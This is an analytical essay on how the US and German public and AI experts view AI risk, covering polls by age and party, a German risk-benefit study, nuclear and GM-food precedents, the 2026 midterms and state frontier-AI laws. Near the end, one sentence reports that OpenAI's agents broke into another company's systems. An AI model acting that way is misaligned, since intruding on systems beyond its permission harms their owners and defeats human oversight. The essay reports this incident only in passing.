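National concern has plateaued since 2023, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Changes in the total amount of news or in the typical expert's view can't easily explain why the two age groups moved in opposite directions.

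Worry about jobs may explain some of the rise in concern about AI among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But it also rose slightly among 50- to 64-year-olds, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell. People's fears for their own work don't follow the same pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing work to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. Young people may be worrying about careers they haven't started yet, which a question about their present job wouldn't measure.

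Adults over 65 are the most concerned group in Pew's survey, although most have retired. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, they were the least likely to expect AI to harm the country, at 30% compared with 47% of adults under 30. An older person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to harm the country much, so a ranking of age groups by worry depends on which question the pollster asked.

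Experts have more to gain from AI. In the 2024 survey by McClain and colleagues, they were about three times as likely as the public to expect AI to benefit them personally, and 73% of experts but only 23% of the public thought it would improve how people do their jobs. Only about one in ten of each group expected a positive effect on elections, where a career in AI offers no obvious advantage. This pattern fits the idea that stakes shape opinion, but people who expect AI to do good are also more likely to choose a career in it, so experts' optimism may have come before their careers.

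Experts with similar credentials can disagree about AI. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned, and 81% of men and 64% of women expected to benefit personally. All of them had written or presented work at an AI conference, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the gap. Men and women may work in different parts of the field or have had different experiences of it.

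### Trust in AI companies

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so most people have to rely on the companies that build it and the officials who oversee them. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% trusted them a lot. People who think these leaders would hide a danger have no reason to worry less when the leaders try to reassure them.

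Distrust of AI companies may help explain why Americans are uneasy about AI, but it doesn't explain much of why they differ from experts. In 2024, 59% of the public and 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Only 15% of experts overall were more concerned than excited, so many of these academics probably distrust the companies but are still optimistic about the technology.

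People also distinguish between trusting an AI tool and trusting how society will use it. YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, even though other polls find them more pessimistic about its effects. A student can rely on a chatbot to explain a chemistry problem and still expect employers to use it instead of hiring her.

Trust in technology also depends on who is using it. In the survey that asked about technology ending the human race, 74% of Americans trusted health care providers to use technology responsibly, and 22% trusted politicians. Biały and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that support for AI depends on people's relationships with institutions, not just on their technical knowledge. A general question about AI doesn't specify who is using it, so some people may answer with a hospital in mind and others a politician.

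### Party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the two groups are now about equally worried. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, which implies a 13-point Republican lead in 2023. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

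By 2026, Democrats had become the more worried party on several other measures. The table shows the shares who told Pew in 2024 and 2026 that they had little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
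| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

These questions measure confidence, so they don't continue Pew's series on concern. But other polls had similar results. In the YouGov poll of September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to consider AI's risks very serious. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had similar views of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris poll and very different ones two years later.

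Party cues could explain this reversal. A *party cue* is a signal from a political leader that supporters use to form an opinion on a subject they know little about. President Trump took office in January 2025 and has called for the United States to dominate AI. In 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI.

But voters may also be judging what the government does. The Trump administration has favoured deregulation, so a Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to lose confidence in federal regulation. Cues from Trump's presidency also can't explain the 15-point rise in Democratic concern between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

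Other results show much less division. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey, 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society. That is a low bar, and because nearly everyone gave the same answer, the question can't show who is most worried. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) offers a better comparison. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say so about AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

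Party may also affect how people see their own prospects. Among employed adults in the same survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. Democrats and Republicans tend to do different jobs, so some of this difference may reflect how exposed their jobs are to AI. The survey did not compare people in the same occupation.

Political party explains little of the difference between the public and experts. In 2025, more than 45% of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts a year earlier.

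### How a German study compared risks and benefits

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* gives the most detailed evidence on values because it separates what people expect of AI from how they judge it. The researchers surveyed 1,100 German adults from a commercial panel and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as AI driving cars, destroying many jobs or acting on moral principles. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall.

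The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood rating of +25 doesn't mean a 25% chance.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more to happen, and saw less risk and more benefit in it. Even so, their average verdict was slightly negative. The researchers then estimated how much each person's ratings of risk (*R*) and benefit (*B*) contributed to their overall verdict (*V*):

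- Experts: *V* = −10.1 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*
- Public: *V* = −3.6 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, about three times as much among experts and twice as much among the public. An extra ten points of risk lowered experts' verdicts by about two points and the public's by almost four.

Suppose Hanna and Emil both rate a new use of AI at +90 for risk and +48 for benefit. Hanna weighs these ratings as the experts did, and Emil weighs them as the public did.

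- Hanna: −10.1 − (0.195 × 90) + (0.623 × 48) = +2.3
- Emil: −3.6 − (0.361 × 90) + (0.703 × 48) = −2.3

Hanna narrowly approves of the technology and Emil narrowly disapproves. They agree about its risk and benefit but disagree about how much risk a given benefit justifies, so new facts about the technology would not necessarily change either person's view.

Such reversals should be uncommon, however, because with risk at +90, Hanna and Emil reach opposite verdicts only if the benefit is between about +45 and +51. The different weights also explain almost none of the average gap between the groups. Putting the experts' average ratings into the public's equation gives a verdict of +0.2, slightly better than the experts' own −4.0. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual −19.7. The experts give risk less weight but start from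 a lower baseline, so the two differences roughly cancel out. The public is more negative mainly because it sees more personal risk and less benefit.

The two samples differ in other ways that could affect these ratings. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with about half of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and public email lists, and surveyed the experts in English and the public in German. They describe the differences between the groups as generally small, and warn that short scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

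### Error and legitimate disagreement

The German study includes some forecasts on which the public and experts can't both be right. The public rated the likelihood that "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" at +18.1, and the experts rated it at −24.2. By the mid-2030s, it should be clear which group's rating was better.

Ratings of personal risk and benefit are harder to call mistaken, because the correct answer differs from person to person. Denise, the hospital billing clerk, and an AI researcher might both see a 60% chance that AI will take over most medical billing by 2032. If it does, Denise expects to lose $20,000 a year in pay and save $1,000 through cheaper services. The researcher expects the same savings and a raise of $15,000. Denise's expected loss is 0.6 × $19,000, or $11,400 a year, and the researcher's expected gain is 0.6 × $16,000, or $9,600. Denise has good reason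 to be more worried, although they agree on the forecast.

The German ratings for "AI destroys many jobs" show a similar disagreement. The public thought this less likely than the experts did (+45.7 against +56.5), and both groups saw about the same personal risk. But the public rated it −33.5 overall, while the experts rated it +2.9. If the public adopted the experts' forecast, it would think large job losses more likely and might well become more worried.

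People can still misjudge the stakes. Denise may overlook a future medical treatment that would do her more good than her salary. The researcher may assume that what is good for AI researchers is good for the country. When Pew asks about AI's effect on the United States, both would be answering for 330 million other people, and either could be wrong. Only the weight a person gives to risk can't be a factual error, though it can be a poor choice if it conflicts with their other goals.

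### The case that fear distorts public judgement

People who think the public is mistaken can point out that its ratings of benefit tend to fall as its ratings of risk rise. The correlation between the two was −0.64 among the German respondents and −0.30 among the experts. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, as a scalpel is, so if people who dislike AI rate it as both risky and useless, a general feeling may be driving both answers. Slovic's work on dread would lead us to expect this for a new technology that few people understand.

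The public also considered some extreme outcomes more plausible than the experts did. It rated AI being "omniscient" within ten years at −14.6, compared with the experts' −55.2, and AI destroying humanity at −19.8, compared with −76.0. The researchers suggest that limited knowledge, uncertainty and negative portrayals of AI may make the public focus on its downsides, but they did not test this explanation.

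Careless answers could account for part of these differences. Someone who clicks at random averages zero, so many such people would pull a group's ratings closer to zero than its members' real views. The overall verdicts suggest that this happened. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43.4 and the experts rated it at −80.8, although the paper's discussion describes the public as the more negative group. It is hard to believe that ordinary Germans object to extinction only about half as strongly as AI researchers do. But random answers can't explain why the public rated a loss of control as likely and the experts rated it as unlikely, or why the public saw more personal risk on average.

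The researchers propose that experts give risk less weight because they are used to AI, but familiarity can distort judgement too, since people can get used to something whether or not it is safe. The experts also thought it less likely than the public did that AI would write scientific articles independently within ten years (+18.5 against +44.0). They may prove right, but other groups of experts have often underestimated AI progress.

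None of these comparisons can show what would happen if a person's knowledge, job or trust changed, because people who differ in one of these ways usually differ in others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could begin to test whether AI use causes hope or hope causes AI use with its existing data, since most of its respondents answered in both spring and summer. If using AI makes people more hopeful, those who started using it between the two surveys should have become less negative by summer. If hope leads people to use AI, these new users should already have been less negative in spring than people who never started.

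## The political record on fear, complacency and regulation

Public worry about AI leads to regulation only if several things happen. People have to support a particular rule, and enough of them have to care about it to change their votes, give money or call their representatives. Legislators then have to pass the rule over any opposition, and a governor or president has to sign and enforce it. Most Americans support rules for AI, but few treat AI as a leading issue, and the process has often stalled at that point.

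### Support for rules and a slower pace

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI. 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. A smaller share, 73%, were concerned about human survival, so some supporters of the requirement must have had other reasons.

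Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what US companies should do next. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News summarised its September poll similarly, saying Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

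In Labow's survey from the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, so he is appealing to one of the public's lower priorities.

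Support for regulating AI is higher among people who are pessimistic about it, but many optimists also want more regulation. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This view was held by 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative and 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. AI experts also tend to worry more about too little regulation than too much.

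### How few voters put AI first

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument* shows that people can believe AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

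By subtraction, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding could explain the difference, so voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have called extinction "likely" without thinking hard about it. Or voters may have expected both parties to handle AI equally badly, which would give even frightened voters no reason to base their vote on it. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

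Measured salience also depends heavily on the question.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |
| NBC News, October 2026 | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the November election | AI is what drove my vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

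*It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites the October figure. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) covers an event where a pollster for the Republican firm Cygnal gave the 1% figure. The first three questions made people choose between AI and other issues, while the exit poll let them call any number of things a major factor. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran than cited AI. Denise, the billing clerk who votes on rent and health insurance, could truthfully have been in both the 56% and the 99%.

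### Why polls overstate support

Poll questions usually describe a rule without the arguments opponents would make against it. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower AI development, but that would not harm most people in a way they would notice. Opponents of a real bill would talk about lost jobs, higher prices and Chinese competition.

The defeat of California's Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, shows how much industry opposition can matter. In September 2012, 61% of the state's voters supported the measure in a poll for the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million opposing it, roughly five times what supporters spent, and argued that labels would raise grocery bills. In November, 51% voted no.

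Opponents may also care more than supporters. Suppose a senator is considering a safety rule that 86% of her state supports and 9% opposes. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote because of it, backing the rule would win her the votes of about 1.7% of the electorate and lose her those of 1.8%. Backing the popular rule would therefore lose her votes overall, even before counting any money that companies might give to her rival.

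Companies can also make opposition to strict rules look more popular than it is. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in 2026 that the pro-industry group Build American AI was advertising a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least $500,000 on ads to recruit them.

### Four combinations of fear and salience

Public attention and organised pressure mostly determine whether a rule passes, but whether it fits the risk depends more on how closely people's beliefs match the evidence. The table judges fit against expert estimates, although that standard is disputed.

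| Public risk estimate | Salience | Do rules pass? | Do they fit the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above experts' | High | Usually, and sometimes quickly | Often stricter than experts would choose |
| Above experts' | Low | Mostly mild ones, such as labels | They do little harm and little good |
| Below experts' | High | Yes, for the harms people notice | They may miss the most severe harms |
| Below experts' | Low | Only if experts, companies or an incident push for them | Usually too weak |

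When people fear a technology more than experts do and also vote on the issue, politicians have good reason to act and little reason to ask whether the rule is proportionate. If the same people rarely think about the technology, companies can usually get a strict proposal weakened to one that costs them little. Voters can also care strongly about a technology they consider low-risk if it is politically important for another reason. For example, they might demand action on AI and electricity bills while considering a major AI disaster unlikely.

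Radon kills people but draws little public fear or attention. When so few people are paying attention to a risk, a small number of specialists or lobbyists can have a lot of influence.

Different AI risks belong in different rows of the table. The public's median estimate for a major AI-caused harm by 2050 is well below the experts', and few voters ranked AI among their top issues before the midterms, so severe harm belongs in the bottom row. Local voters care a great deal about data centres, but there is no agreed expert estimate to compare with their objections to noise, water use and power bills. The public expects more overall job losses than experts do, but no large rise in unemployment has yet made AI the main economic issue.

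### Whether other worries carry safety rules or displace them

People who worry about jobs, children or data centres can help pass rules on catastrophic AI risk without having thought about that risk. In summer 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it within 24 hours, which led to the proposal's defeat. Her stated objections concerned children and musicians, but the defeat left California free to pass a law on catastrophic AI risk that September.

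Some advocates want to build on such overlaps. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that people working on AI policy should join economic populist movements and focus on issues rooted in ordinary people's lives. Such a coalition would have more voters than one concerned with loss of control, but it might also want different laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes "AI populists" as people who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They could win higher taxes on AI companies and tighter limits on layoffs but leave untested models on the market.

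Data centres show how displacement could work. Voters' main worry about them is higher electricity prices, according to Reason. A town's ban on them does not change how a company tests its models. Enough bans could slow AI development by limiting computing power, but companies might build elsewhere, and the bans would not help anyone identify dangerous systems. Laws about children's chatbots may not help much with extreme risks either. At the event Mills covered, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

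Linking safety to data centres could also divide the parties. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and on regulation, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters are less supportive of data centres than their representatives, since most of those in the CBS News exit polls opposed one in their area. A safety bill tied to a data-centre moratorium would still lose some Republicans in Congress who might have supported the bill alone.

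### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of fear leading to strict regulation. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American television, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns had portrayed it since 1945. Until the late 1960s, nearly all presented it as progress. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, it attracted little attention because journalists had no established story in which a civilian reactor was a threat. By the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the anti-nuclear movement had supplied several such stories, and coverage often described nuclear power as a technology that had escaped human control.

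Gamson and Modigliani treated news and opinion as two systems that develop side by side, with journalists drawing on popular ideas and the public drawing on the news. They did not conclude that the press had simply changed people's minds. Most Americans supported building more reactors before Three Mile Island, but by the early 1980s most polls found majorities opposed. The accident, the coverage and the protests could all have contributed to this shift.

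Part of the policy response to the Three Mile Island accident addressed the failures it exposed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year and required better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The industry also created its own body to inspect plants. Utilities had already cut their reactor orders sharply before the accident, as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, so public fear alone did not end American reactor construction.

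Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan is a better example of fear producing a poor rule. The government had recently extended the life of its reactors. Within months of the disaster, it shut eight of them and set a deadline for closing the rest. The policy was meant to protect people, but Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. That count leaves out nuclear waste and the small chance of a very large accident, which also concerned Germans who opposed nuclear power.

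### Genetically modified food

Scientists and the public have disagreed more about genetically modified food than about almost any other technology. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of members of the largest US scientific society considered the food safe to eat, compared with 37% of US adults. A US National Academies review the following year found no evidence that the engineered crops then on sale posed more risk to human health than conventional ones.

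The public was sceptical of genetically modified crops in both Europe and the United States, but the rules differed greatly. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, then required labels and tracing from farm to shop, and in 2015 let national governments ban cultivation. When approvals stopped, Europeans had recently learned that mad cow disease could infect people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, and many no longer trusted food regulators. In the United States the issue drew less attention, and most modified crops reached shops without labels. Vermont eventually required labels, and Congress responded in 2016 with a national disclosure rule that overrode Vermont's and let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the packet.

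The American case is a warning for supporters of state AI laws, because a strict state rule can lead companies to seek a weaker national one. It also shows that policy does not depend only on the gap between scientists' and the public's views, since trust in regulators and the strength of organised opposition mattered at least as much.

Specialists were less alarmed than laypeople about genetically modified food and nuclear power, but many AI experts give substantial probabilities of severe harm, sometimes higher than the public's. Dismissing public worry about AI as another panic over food labels therefore assumes a reassuring expert consensus that doesn't exist. Seed companies and utilities insisted that their products were safe, whereas Fortune reported that by autumn 2026 leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear licensing system that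 was already in place when Three Mile Island failed.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that this gives them new power to investigate the administration, block its nominees and pass bills. By Gage's count, they flipped more than 40 House seats. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers to build. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

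Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the national result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the party with using voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside local contests. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters were most concerned about the economy.

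Reason tries to reconcile the polls by arguing that anger about data centres is partly anger about prices. That is plausible, but it makes AI's contribution impossible to measure, since any vote about electricity bills could count as a vote about AI. Reason also acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is evidence against its view. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

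Newsweek's early count found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that AI affected the results unless we also know the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans favour AI development, many boosters will lose in any election that goes badly for the party.

Campaign money is a better test, because some groups supported candidates of both parties. Gage compares *super PACs*, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. Those focused on AI spent $72.3 million, $27.9 million of it from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules.

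| Group | Aim | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national law that overrides the states | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Lost its three main competitive races |
| Public First | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Making AI industry money a liability | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

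Public First's record in the general election suggests that party mattered more than AI. It backed candidates from both parties who shared its general aims, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

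Gage warns that the 11 defeats are hard to separate from the Democratic wave, because most of the targets were Republicans. One was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, whose loss the wave can't explain, but a single race is too little evidence for a general claim about AI money.

Individual voters seem to have behaved in the same way. In the CBS News exit polls, most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still voted mainly for Republicans. Opposition to data centres seldom overrode party in national races, which also involved taxes, immigration and the president, but it won almost everywhere it was on the ballot as a separate question.

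Politicians can respond to an issue without losing votes over it. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that counted advertisements against technology or data centres by Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, though he said at the event Mills covered that he had not seen the governors' internal polling.

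### State laws and the White House accord

Three states have passed laws on severe AI risk, and these laws have a different history from the votes on data centres. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| State | In force | Main requirements for developers of the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
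| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

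California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, so neither law was a response to the AI incidents of 2026 or to the midterms. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, so that law was not a response to the public warnings AI researchers gave that September.

General support for regulation can't explain the timing either, because most Americans already wanted more of it in 2024, when California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. After the veto he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more transparency from AI companies, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used it in drafting SB 53, which Anthropic then endorsed. Expert advocacy and a change in what at least one company would accept therefore explain the law better than a change in public opinion does. The state could pass the law because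 the federal moratorium had failed, and public support probably made it safer for the governor to sign.

New York's RAISE Act shows how a rule can weaken after legislators have passed it. In December 2025 Transformer reported that the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, was trying to turn it into something like California's law. Few voters would have noticed the difference between the two texts. Low public attention therefore matters even when a popular bill becomes law, because the details are settled among people who are paying attention, such as the companies affected.

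The main federal result so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

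By the time the accord was signed, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, company leaders were asking for a slower pace, and an election was five weeks away. In Labow's survey, which finished the day before the signing, only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. The incidents and the company leaders' requests probably mattered most, since they explain why the agreement came in September and why its signatories accepted it. Public disapproval gave the White House a reason to want an agreement before the election, but nobody has published evidence of how the decision was made.

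Public opinion has its clearest effect in the local data-centre votes, where voters made the rules themselves, though campaigners had to put the measures on the ballot. Public and company influence are also hard to separate in the campaign for stronger safety laws, because Anthropic supplied much of the money. A pro-safety advertisement may show a legislator public pressure, a company's preferences or both.

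### Whether public pressure improves the rules

The case for public pressure begins with the AI companies' resources. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Companies can also withdraw their support for rules. The AI Now Institute says they presented themselves as strongly in favour of regulation in 2023 and argues that this did not last. The White House accord also depends on the companies' goodwill. A binding law would not require Americans to trust the leaders of AI companies, which few of them do.

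Expert advocacy can produce a modest law without much public attention, as in California, but it's less likely to produce one that companies strongly oppose. Hashim expects the midterms to change this in Congress, because members will be less afraid of the industry's campaign money. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill that is stronger than the proposed FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it, or enough Republicans would have to help override his veto.

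The case against relying on public pressure is that it favours rules about things people can picture, such as data centres, over rules about things hardly anyone can judge, such as whether a safety test detects dangerous behaviour. Pressure can also build before anyone knows how to respond. When asked what governments should do about workers' fears, Mamo admitted that there was no robust set of policies yet. Public opinion can also be inconsistent. Jain reports that in most industries voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

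LawAI, a research institute, proposes an approach it calls "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. This would reduce the risk of a hasty, badly designed rule. The approach's weakness is political, because officials have little reason to spend money and attention on building institutions when the public isn't worried.

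Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If AI became a leading issue as suddenly, legislators would have little time to draft new bills. After Three Mile Island, the United States had a regulator that could respond to public alarm with specific changes to training and equipment. For AI, Congress would have to choose among existing bills, so the law would be shaped by the companies and advocates who had worked on them while few voters were paying attention.
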